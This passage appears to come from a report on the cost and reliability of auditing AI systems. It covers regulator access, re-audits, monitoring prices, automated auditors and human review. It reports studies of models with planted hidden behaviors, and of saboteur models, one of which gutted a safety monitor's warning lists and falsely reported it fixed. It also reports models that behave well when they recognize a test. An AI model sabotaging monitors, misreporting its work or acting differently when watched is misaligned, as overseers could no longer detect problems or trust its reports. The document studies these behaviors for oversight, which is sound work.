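A regulator could already require black-box fairness audits with a minimum number of queries, since deeper access adds little to them. For audits of deception or of the company's honesty, it could require confidence scores and the activations of at least one hidden layer. It would be unwise to specify which layer, because the last layer was enough to detect lies, but detecting the cheating company also required the first. The law could instead require companies to run an approved auditor's code on any layer, using their own machines, so that the weights would also stay within the company.

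Search access to training data may be more valuable than either. It was the most useful resource in the hidden-objective exercise, and it doesn't depend on immature tools. Companies will resist, because training data includes trade secrets and personal information, but a search tool that returns short passages reveals much less than a copy of the data would.

The work is affordable for a large developer. Two interpretability engineers working for four weeks at $300 an hour would cost $96,000, about a fifth of the hypothetical $450,000 audit. Computing would add little to the cost if they used probes and read only selected passages. For models with downloadable weights, the regulator could commission the work without the company's cooperation, but would still need permission to see the training data. At companies that don't release their weights, embedded evaluators could do the work. Anthropic's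 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

Requiring models to pass a lie detector before release would be a mistake. The detectors do badly on unfamiliar lies, and the rule would give developers a strong incentive to train a model until it passes, whether or not it has become more honest. A regulator could more reasonably require companies to disclose what their interpretability teams found, including inconclusive results, and to let the auditor choose some of the transcripts those teams examine.

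Oversight rules could also require companies to keep a model available for study after a serious incident. Storage would cost very little, since the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Running the model safely is harder, because the auditor would be working with a system that has already broken out of one test environment. The isolated computers and security staff would probably cost far more than the storage.

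## The cost of auditing each deployment and each update

Most people never use a model in the form its developer's auditors examined. A deployer, such as a hospital, employer or software firm, rents the model through an API, gives it standing instructions, connects it to data and tools, and offers it to users. Any of these choices can change a test result. A model that won't suggest a drug dose to a member of the public may do so when a hospital's instructions say the user is a nurse. The hospital probably wants this behavior, but the developer's auditors never tested it because they examined the model without those instructions.

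Testing every combination in advance would cost too much. Five sets of instructions, four sets of tools, three kinds of data and four groups of users make 240 combinations. At $6,000 each, the cost calculated earlier for 3,000 short agent runs, testing them all would cost $1.44 million, and the next version of the model would make the results outdated. A single deployer uses only one or a few of these combinations, so testing is cheapest at the deployer.

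### What an audit at the developer can settle

An auditor can check some things once for all deployers, because no deployer can change them. These include how well the developer protects the weights, what the training data contained, and how its managers decide on releases.

Findings about dangerous abilities also carry over fairly well from one deployment to another. Brundage and colleagues point out that estimating the upper limit of a model's risks requires testing a version without safeguards. If that version can't help anyone build a virus, even with good tools, a hospital's instructions won't give it that ability. But a deployer who trains the model further or connects it to specialist data may give it abilities that the auditor didn't find.

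Findings about good behavior carry over less well, because they depend on the situation. Developers try to cover more situations in their own testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists simulated deployments among its methods, alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits. But a developer can only simulate uses it knows about. Someone at the hospital still has to find out whether the tool reads the hospital's own records correctly, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether busy doctors check what it writes.

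For one deployment, the cost in the first year is:

cost per deployment = shared model audit / number of deployments + local testing + yearly re-audits + continuous checking

The first term shrinks quickly as more deployments share the audit. If ten deployments split the hypothetical $450,000 audit, each one's share is $45,000. If 1,000 deployments split it, each share is $450. The other terms don't shrink when more companies adopt the model.

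### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues say an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to decide how often to check each part of a company by how quickly it changes. Governance, security and safety culture change slowly and need an in-depth review once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Settings, API behavior and the way people use the product change constantly, so they need continuous automated checks.

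They also propose that every certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model, and define which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the certificate is downgraded or flagged until someone reviews it. A simpler alternative is an expiry date. Aviation already has a version of the first rule, which requires a company to apply for an amended certificate if its changes take it outside the requirements.

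A hospital tool that summarizes patient records would clearly need a new audit if it switched to a new model version, gained permission to order tests, or was made available for patients to use directly, but not if only its logo changed. Most changes fall between these extremes, and the field has no agreed threshold for which of them require a new audit, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for which errors are material.

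A lot of money depends on that threshold. Suppose the hospital adjusts the tool's instructions every week, and a re-audit takes 100 hours at $175 an hour. Re-auditing after all 52 adjustments would cost $910,000 a year, while re-auditing after only the two biggest would cost $35,000. The hospital could also test the tool on a fixed set of 300 cases with known answers after each adjustment, and call in the auditor only if the results change. At an assumed 50 cents a case, these tests would add $7,800 a year.

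Such a small set catches only large changes. If the tool gets 5 percent of cases wrong, the difference between two independent runs of 300 cases has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 300) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

so a rise from 5 to 8 percent could pass for noise. For a rise of one point to stand out at two standard errors, the hospital would need about 3,800 cases, which would cost $1,900 each time. (Using the same cases before and after the change reduces the noise somewhat.)

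### The price of checking every step

Re-audits can't show what a tool does between audits. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of having a second model check an agent after each step. The second model sees everything the agent has done so far, but not how the task will end, and either lets the agent continue or raises an alarm. It looks for mistakes that would make the task fail rather than for misconduct, but reading the agent's work should cost about the same in both cases.

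The researchers compared commercial models with their own small model, AgentForesight-7B, which runs on a single processor. Tasks in their dataset averaged 11.5 steps. The table uses their prices from May 2026 and scales them to a whole task and to a billion checks.

| Checking model | Price per 1,000 checks | Delay per check | Price per task | Delay per task | Price of a billion checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
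| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.24 | 10.6 seconds | 0.3 cents | 2 minutes | $239,000 |
| AgentForesight-7B | About $0.69 | 1.0 second | 0.8 cents | 12 seconds | $687,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.92 | 12.1 seconds | 1.1 cents | 2.3 minutes | $918,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.83 | 1.3 seconds | 2.1 cents | 15 seconds | $1.83 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.97 | 25.8 seconds | 3.4 cents | 4.9 minutes | $2.97 million |
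| GPT-4.1 | $3.69 | 3.6 seconds | 4.2 cents | 42 seconds | $3.69 million |

Zhang and colleagues list no charge per check for their own model, so the 69 cents covers processor time, assuming the $2.40 an hour used earlier for interpretability work. If each processor ran one check at a time, a billion checks would keep 33 processors busy for a year. On these assumptions, the small model is more expensive than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though about ten times as fast. A server that handled many checks at once would lower the cost.

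At Claude Haiku 4.5's price, a check costs less than a fifth of a cent, and a billion checks cost $1.83 million. If the product carries out a billion tasks of 11.5 steps each, checking every step costs $21 million. Longer tasks cost disproportionately more to check, just as they do to run, because each check rereads the earlier steps. For a task of N steps of equal length, the checking model reads N(N + 1)/2 steps' worth of text. A 200-step task is 17 times as long as an 11.5-step one but involves about 280 times as much reading, which could raise the cost of checking it with Haiku from 2 cents to almost $6. Caching would avoid a good part of that increase.

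Someone also has to review the alarms, which can cost more than the checks. AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm on 2.4 percent of runs where nothing was wrong, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 percent. A billion checks cover about 87 million tasks. If nothing was wrong in any of them and a person paid $175 an hour spent two minutes on each alarm, the reviews would cost about $12 million with AgentForesight-7B and about $300 million with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cheapest checker in the table, is therefore poor value unless something cheaper than a person screens its alarms first.

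### What OpenAI's 20 percent covers

OpenAI sorts its alarms in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. If c₀ is the cost of the first check, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the next two, and e₁ and e₂ are the shares of cases passed on to them, the average cost of checking one item is:

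c₀ + e₁c₁ + e₁e₂c₂ + …

In Goodfire's study of false statements, checking an item cost about 0.04 cents with a probe and 3.5 cents with the judge. At those prices, sending a billion items to the judge would cost $35 million. Running the probes on every item and sending 1 percent to the judge would cost about $740,000, or 0.074 cents an item. The probes were run on a small model, so probing a frontier model would cost more.

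OpenAI has published one figure for its own costs, and people often misquote it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August 18, puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, which includes the attempts it makes during training by trial and error. At that time, OpenAI required monitoring for two groups of work:

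- all such training, and all evaluations, in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools
- any other use of Astra with tools (Astra was then unreleased, and OpenAI thought it might have critical cyber abilities)

The 20 percent is therefore added to the computing that the monitored work uses, and OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) instead described it as 20 percent of computing being used to watch OpenAI's own systems, which would be far more. If the monitored work made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add only 2 percent to the total. OpenAI didn't give the actual share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real increase. A spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal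 research and that customers wouldn't pay for it.

For an auditor, a 20 percent surcharge is bearable. It would add $6,000 to the $30,000 cost of 3,000 cyber runs.

The figure covers only computing, and OpenAI also needs people to respond to alarms. For the most serious ones, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Keeping one person from each team available at all hours takes 26,280 hours a year, or $4.6 million at $175 an hour. The real cost is lower because people on call mostly do other work. Still, a company with one small AI product couldn't copy this arrangement.

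### Checking one call in a hundred

The obvious way to save money is to check a random sample. If an auditor checks a fraction f of all calls and some harmful event happens k times, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The costs below are for a product that handles a billion calls a year, with one check per call at Claude Haiku 4.5's price.

| Share checked | Cost | Event happens 10 times | Event happens 100 times | Event happens 1,000 times |
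|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1.83 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | $183,000 | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | $18,300 | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | $1,830 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A 1 percent sample is excellent value for measuring how often common problems occur, since ten million checks give a very precise rate. It is poor at ruling out rare disasters. If none of the ten million checks finds a problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10 million by the statistical rule of three, or 300 cases a year. Sampling also can't stop a disaster in the 99 percent of calls that nobody checks.

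The deployer can do better by choosing which calls to sample. Suppose 2 percent of calls give the model tools that can do lasting damage, such as sending money or deleting records. Checking all of those calls and 1 percent of the rest costs about $55,000, or about 3 percent of the full price. For agents, the sample should consist of whole tasks, because single steps are hard to interpret out of context.

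### A hospital, an employer and a chatbot

The table applies the formula to three products. All the quantities are assumptions. Labor costs $175 an hour, and a person takes five minutes to read one output. The hospital and the employer use a model with 1,000 deployments, while the chatbot's developer uses its model only for the chatbot.

| | Hospital tool | Hiring tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
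| Use in a year | 200,000 record summaries | 50,000 ranked applications | 1 billion answers |
| Share of model audit | $450 | $450 | $450,000 |
| Local testing | 300 hours: $52,500 | 120 hours, $400 in tokens: $21,400 | 2,000 hours, $50,000 in tokens: $400,000 |
| Re-audits | Two of 100 hours: $35,000 | Two of 40 hours, with tokens: $14,800 | Four, each at half the cost of the two rows above: $1.7 million |
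| Continuous checking | 5 cents a summary, people read 1%: $39,200 | 0.5 cents an application, people read 1%: $7,500 | 0.074 cents an answer, people read 10,000: $886,000 |
| Total | $127,000 | $44,000 | $3.4 million |
| Cost per use | 64 cents | 88 cents | 0.3 cents |

The chatbot's audits cost 27 times as much as the hospital's in total, but about 1/200 as much per use. Labor makes up 92 percent of the hospital's audit costs, so cheaper tokens would barely reduce them.

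A large hospital can probably afford 64 cents a summary. A clinic that produces 5,000 summaries a year but needs the same testing would pay about $89,000, or almost $18 a summary. At the same hourly rate, that would pay for six minutes of a doctor's time, and the tool may save no more than that on each summary.

Small deployers also have too little data. If an employer has 400 real applicants, split evenly between two groups, the standard error of the measured gap in the tool's recommendation rates can be as high as 5 percentage points. Spending more on the audit wouldn't reduce that error, because it wouldn't add real applicants.

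The tool's vendor can help with both problems. If the vendor did 80 percent of the testing and re-auditing once for 50 clinics, each clinic's cost would fall to about $20,000, or $4 a summary. The vendor could also pool results from many employers that use the same version with the same settings. Each customer would still have to test the tool with its own data and staff.

Audit work done at the developer costs each deployer even less, because all 1,000 deployers share the price. Raising the shared audit by one assurance level, from AAL-1 to AAL-2, would bring its price to about $1 million and the hospital's share to $1,000. For an extra $550, the hospital would get a much better examination of the model than it could commission itself. This only works if deployers can see enough of the results to rely on them. If all 1,000 spent 40 hours each repeating the developer's tests, they would waste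 $7 million in total.

Updates shift costs from the developer to deployers. When a developer withdraws an old version, every deployer has to move to a new one and test it. If 1,000 deployers each spent $17,500 on a re-audit, as the hospital does, one update would cost them $17.5 million, 39 times the price of the shared audit, and the developer would pay none of it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn their auditors of upcoming changes, and deployers need the same warning. If a detailed account of the changes let deployers skip half of their tests, it would save them nearly $9 million per update. Keeping old versions available for longer would also help, because deployers could skip some updates.

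## What automation makes cheaper and what still needs people

Labor made up 92 percent of the audit costs in the hospital example, so making audits cheaper mainly means reducing the work people do. Automated auditors, which are AI systems that plan, run or grade parts of an audit, already do some of that work. The best known is Petri, which was used for the realistic audits priced earlier. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

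### From one paragraph to a scored transcript

A Petri audit starts when a person writes a seed, a paragraph describing a situation and the behavior to test for. One of the built-in seeds tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. A model called the auditor then invents the user, writes the standing instructions for the target (the model under test), and talks to it for up to 30 turns. If the target refuses to go along, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, and cites specific messages to justify each score. People then read the transcripts with the worst scores and decide which ones matter.

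According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the full set of more than 170 seeds typically takes a few hours to run. The conversations would cost about $245 at $1.44 each, the price of a plain audit of Claude Opus 4.8 in the earlier comparison. Writing and revising seeds takes people longer. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers wrote 70 new seeds and spent most of their time thinking of behaviors that a model might show. They then tried drafts on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrote whatever had misled the auditor.

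Petri 3.0, from May 2026, separates the auditor from the target so that users can change one without the other. It also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which generates a suite of scenarios for one behavior that a person names and runs them with Petri's auditor. Petri is better for finding problems that nobody has named yet, and Bloom is better for measuring how often a known problem occurs. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that other companies and governments will see Petri's results as neutral.

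Neither tool can judge how much a bad transcript matters, so someone who knows how customers use the product has to. Anthropic points out that the answer depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there.

### How often automated auditors find a planted problem

Researchers test an automated auditor by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic's team described three such agents in July 2025, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. Another built evaluations, 88 percent of which measured what they were supposed to. The hardest job was finding the root cause of a model's misbehavior. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, a single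 agent did this 10 to 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of several investigations raised the rate to 42 percent.

People had done better on a similar exercise. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes that earlier exercise, in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective in the model that flattered its graders. But human teams are expensive, and they can't retake the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a much larger test for automated auditors, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. The researchers taught the behavior through either example conversations or documents about the model, and then trained the model in one of two ways not to confess.

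The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools the investigator had | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a version of the target steered toward honesty | 22.3% |
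| Chat and a helper that has the target continue many different texts | 58.0% |

How the researchers trained the target model mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Auditors don't know which type a real model resembles.

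These rates could understate or overstate what a real audit would find. A stronger investigator with a bigger budget would probably find more. But an auditor who gets ten guesses has to check them all, and behaviors that researchers plant through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge by accident.

Surprisingly, the investigator did worse when it had Petri's summaries. It questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it spent its questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behavior. The summaries did help with some behaviors. The investigator caught the model deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and in 17 without them. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, the summaries cut successes from 60 to 37. An auditor would probably do best to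 run both methods separately and combine the findings.

Repeating one method helps less than the averages suggest. If every try had the same independent 13 percent chance of success, four tries would succeed at least once about 43 percent of the time. But on one model skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and 15 of 16 with a better tool, so paying for another 16 runs with ordinary chat would have wasted money.

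### The saboteurs that the summary missed

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the combination that Anthropic uses, an automated auditor and an expert (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for and reported the problem as fixed.

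The automated auditor ran with the settings used in real pre-release audits, which produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for all three saboteurs and below 50 percent for both harmless models.

Without Bowman, the automated auditor would have caught one of the three. It had scored nearly all the incriminating transcripts correctly, but the evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehavior of other kinds. Bowman found the evidence by opening the highest-scoring transcripts, often those that scored highest for bizarre behavior. At ten minutes per transcript, a person can review only 12 in two hours.

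The result is encouraging but rests on very few models. A method that catches three out of three could still have a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, because at that rate it would catch all three about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, and the reviewer was one of the most experienced people in the field. Still, the practical lesson is that an automated auditor should give people its worst transcripts as well as its summary, which costs almost nothing.

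### Two detection rates, multiplied

In this arrangement, a problem comes to light only if the machine flags it and a person then recognizes it:

share of problems found = machine detection rate × human detection rate

If an automated grader flags 80 percent of problems and reviewers recognize 90 percent of those, the audit finds 72 percent. The grader's false alarms determine most of the cost, though they don't affect that percentage. Suppose an auditor has a million transcripts from a company's agents, of which 100 contain a serious problem. A grader with a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags about 10,000 harmless transcripts. At ten minutes each, people need about 1,667 hours to read them, more than the 1,600 hours of expert time in the whole hypothetical $450,000 audit.

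| Method | Hours spent on harmless transcripts | Cost at $175 an hour | Problems found out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 166,700 | $29.2 million | 90 |
| One grader with 1% false alarms | 1,667 | $292,000 | 72 |
| A stricter grader: 0.1% false alarms, but it flags only 60% of problems | 167 | $29,000 | 54 |
| A second grader removes 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones | 167 | $29,000 | 65 |
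| A second grader removes 50% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones | 833 | $146,000 | 65 |

Adding one grader cuts the cost of reading by 99 percent from the first row, which no auditor could afford. A second grader is also worth adding because it saves up to 1,500 hours, although it causes the audit to miss about seven problems. It helps far less if it is similar to the first, since similar models tend to raise the same false alarms.

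The human detection rate can also vary. With one grader, only about one in 126 flagged transcripts contains a real problem, and a person who has read 100 harmless ones in a row may well skim the next. If reviewers recognize 60 percent of the real problems they see instead of 90 percent, the audit finds 48 problems instead of 72. Raising the machine's detection rate from 80 to 95 percent would then increase the total only to 57.

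A test before release produces far fewer false alarms to review. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, 2,100 transcripts produce 21 false alarms, which take three and a half hours to read. The review becomes expensive when the auditor wants to search a large company's logs.

### Do automated auditors make an audit cheap?

The automated part of an audit is cheap. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an AI agent searched for weaknesses in models' safeguards. In April 2026, two searches cost $115.85 in API fees and took about 15 hours, and testing each further model with the results costs $1 to $3. Grading took 54 to 72 percent of the money because three models judged every reply. By comparison, the low estimate given earlier for five days of a specialist red-teamer's work was $6,000.

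That price relies on earlier human work. Gautam and colleagues checked the graders against 1,100 replies that people had already labeled for other projects. At two minutes each, labeling those replies from scratch would cost about $6,400, or 55 times as much as the searches.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* shows a similar pattern for faulty benchmark tasks. At the May 2026 price of about $0.60 a task mentioned earlier, checking all 34,285 tasks in the study would cost about $20,600. The auditing agent reported major faults in 8,819 of them. If a person spent ten minutes on each of those, the review would take 1,470 hours and cost $257,000, more than twelve times as much as the automated check. Reviewers who checked a sample of 56 major findings fully confirmed 73 percent, so discarding every flagged task without review would throw out many good ones.

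The $450,000 full audit sets aside 1,000 hours for evaluations and red-teaming, and another 600 for documents, interviews, planning and writing the report. If automation did 80 percent of the testing work and doubled the $60,000 token bill, the auditor would save $140,000 in labor and spend $60,000 more on tokens. The audit would then cost $370,000, which is 18 percent less. AI can also speed up some of the other 600 hours of work, but someone still has to talk to the company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents achieves no more than giving none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

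That goes too far, given what AI readers found in the transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry. But the researchers also needed answers from OpenAI's staff.

Automation makes tests much cheaper and audits somewhat cheaper. A rule that requires a fixed set of automated tests could cost a developer a few thousand dollars, while one that requires someone to vouch for the results would still cost hundreds of thousands.

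### Graders that are wrong in the same way

An automated judge can be consistently wrong, so running it again gives the same wrong answer. Gautam and colleagues' automated graders first used a common set of instructions that led them to flag replies as harmful for merely discussing a harmful topic. Only 66.5 percent of the flagged replies were harmful according to human labels. New instructions to judge whether a reply would help someone do harm raised that to 91.3 percent, but the share of harmful replies that the graders caught fell from 90.6 to 86.0 percent. An audit using the first instructions would have made every model look worse than it was, and nobody would have known without the human labels.

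Judges can also be too lenient, as the AI readers were in the OpenAI inquiry, or can mistake what they see for a more familiar behavior. In *AuditBench*, Petri's summaries of one model correctly described enthusiasm that grew with every message, but the investigator interpreted this as flattering the user and missed the planted behavior.

Using a second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If each judge misses a share q of the problems and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

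q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two judges each miss 20 percent of problems and their misses are uncorrelated, together they miss only 4 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12 percent, and with a correlation of 1, the second judge adds nothing. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so their misses probably correlate more than those of models from different developers. Gautam and colleagues used judges from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek for this reason. For its published Petri comparisons in January 2026, Anthropic similarly used two auditors and three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both auditors ran 181 seeds on each target, and all three judges scored the results, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target.

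Confidentiality makes that harder inside a company, as it did in the OpenAI inquiry. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and Treutlein and colleagues note that a misaligned Claude could in theory undermine this work. In their exercise, one of the two harmless models produced a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Researchers had also used that model to grade the saboteurs' behavior before the exercise.

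### Models that recognize the test

Evaluation awareness lowers the machine's detection rate, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test gives the judge nothing to flag.

Some misbehavior is rare even without this complication. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that a bad action may appear in only 5 percent of runs, while many audits run each scenario once. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the action, an auditor needs 59 runs of the scenario. Doing this for all 181 seed scenarios takes about 10,700 audits, which would cost $15,400 at $1.44 each. If the model recognizes half of the runs as tests and behaves well in those, the auditor needs 119 runs per scenario, and the total rises to $31,000. If it recognizes 90 percent, the auditor needs 598 runs per scenario, for a total of $156,000. More runs will not help if the model can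 tell every time that a particular scenario is a test.

It therefore makes sense to spend money on realism first, although the most thorough method multiplies the cost of an audit by about 20. Cheaper methods can achieve some of that realism. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers rewrote the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent. With that reduction, a model that had mentioned a test in 40 percent of transcripts would still mention one in 21 percent. The researchers counted only awareness that the models put into words, and they have no firm evidence on how much unspoken awareness fell.

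To make the tests more like real work, the researchers moved opportunities for misbehavior to later in the conversation and surrounded them with dull material, but some models then missed the opportunities. A low score after such a change can mean that the model chose not to misbehave or that it never noticed the opportunity, and a person has to read the transcripts to find out which.

Giving the auditor a company's real instructions, tools and code has worked better. In a March 2026 test, Anthropic found that this raised the share of audits that looked more real than genuine use from 4.6 to 32.8 percent (a perfect imitation would reach 50). Better user messages alone did little. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* attributes this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of long conversations. Harmful scenarios are hard to avoid,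 because an auditor has to make harmful requests to test how a model handles them.

It is still unclear how much evaluation awareness distorts results. In the March 2026 test for cheating on coding tasks, the cheating rate didn't change significantly when the audits became more realistic. Most models in the Petri 2.0 comparison also misbehaved about as often as before. But in the earlier steering experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only after researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. The effect probably varies with the model and the behavior, so auditors can't correct for it with a standard factor.

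The problem is also becoming harder to detect. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce reported that models change their behavior depending on who they think is asking. The effect was small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. Audits that measure awareness by searching the reasoning for words like "test" will miss more cases.

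Chiodo proposes sampling real use, which gives the model no sign that it is being audited. Steinhardt objects that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and an auditor with enough money would run automated audits before release and sample real use afterward.

### Testing the auditor

Auditors can measure their own detection rate as researchers do, by testing themselves on planted problems. A small number of problems gives an imprecise estimate, since finding 7 of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. *AuditBench* reduces that uncertainty with 16 runs on each of 56 models, or 896 runs for each set of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the models, so anyone can reuse the benchmark.

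A good result on planted problems doesn't guarantee a good result on the company's own model. An auditor could also hide 100 transcripts with known problems among the million real ones and count how many the reviewers report. This directly measures the combined detection rate, which is the share of problems the machine flags multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch. If the true combined rate is 72 percent, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. Preparing each planted transcript might take half an hour, so the check would cost about $8,750, or 3 percent of the cost of reviewing the false alarms.

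The auditor's scores also need careful interpretation, because the average score on a set of seeds depends on how many of them invite the behavior being measured, and that number is largely arbitrary. Anthropic's researchers therefore use Petri's scores mainly to compare models. If a regulator required every model to score below a fixed number, whether a model passed would depend mostly on which seeds were chosen.

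### The case for wide and imperfect coverage

These faults are not a reason for auditors to automate less. When Anthropic first released Petri in October 2025, it argued that a model has far more possible behaviors than researchers can test by hand. Even a careful human team will miss a problem if it never tries the scenario that reveals it.

Suppose a problem shows up in 1 percent of all scenarios. A human team tests 50 of them and recognizes the problem 95 percent of the time when it appears. Its chance of finding the problem at least once is

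1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.95)⁵⁰ ≈ 38 percent

An automated auditor tests 700 scenarios but flags the problem only 40 percent of the time, and reviewers recognize 90 percent of what it flags. Its chance is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.9)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 92 percent

Even if the automated auditor could not detect half of all kinds of problems, its overall chance of finding a problem would be 46 percent, still higher than the human team's.

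The benchmark study supports this argument. Its agent independently found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of one coding benchmark had fixed. It also examined 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 42 percent of the tasks from safety benchmarks. If each task took half an hour, having people check all 34,285 would cost $3 million. Nobody was going to pay for that, so although the agent misses a third of the faults, most of the tasks would have gone unchecked without it.

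The calculation holds only if the 700 scenarios differ in the ways that matter. Seven hundred variations on one theme would give little more information than a handful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Petri's default seeds were mostly about dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so they were a poor way to find a model that invents citations. The best use of the hours that automation saves may therefore be to have people with different backgrounds write more seeds.

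Auditors may also spend the savings on more runs, as Brundage and colleagues expect. If the price of a run falls by 90 percent and the auditor runs ten times as many, producing 21,000 transcripts instead of 2,100, the token bill stays at about $3,000. But false alarms rise from 21 to 210, and the time to review them rises from 3.5 hours to 35. The audit would cover far more, but the extra review would add about $5,500 to its cost.

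## What happens to audit quality when fees and hours are cut

An auditor who saves money through automation can run more tests or charge less. A company that has to buy an audit but gains little from a thorough one will probably prefer the lower price. Auditors who compete for these clients may cut their fees even when their own costs haven't fallen, until the fee no longer covers the work described in the audit report.

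The best evidence of what auditors do in that situation comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, take air and wastewater samples, and have a laboratory analyze them. The rules are strict on paper. Each audit team needs four people with suitable degrees and can audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm can audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports.

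Auditing a textile plant properly, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the college staff found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

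The auditors reported 73 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Such readings look plausible and attract little attention. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator considered them useless for enforcement. But identifying the false readings in a report took a second measurement.

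### The same auditors under different terms

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid the fee from a central fund. They set the fee at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit, and had engineers re-check a random 20 percent of the readings without warning. In the second year they tied the fee to accuracy, paying the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

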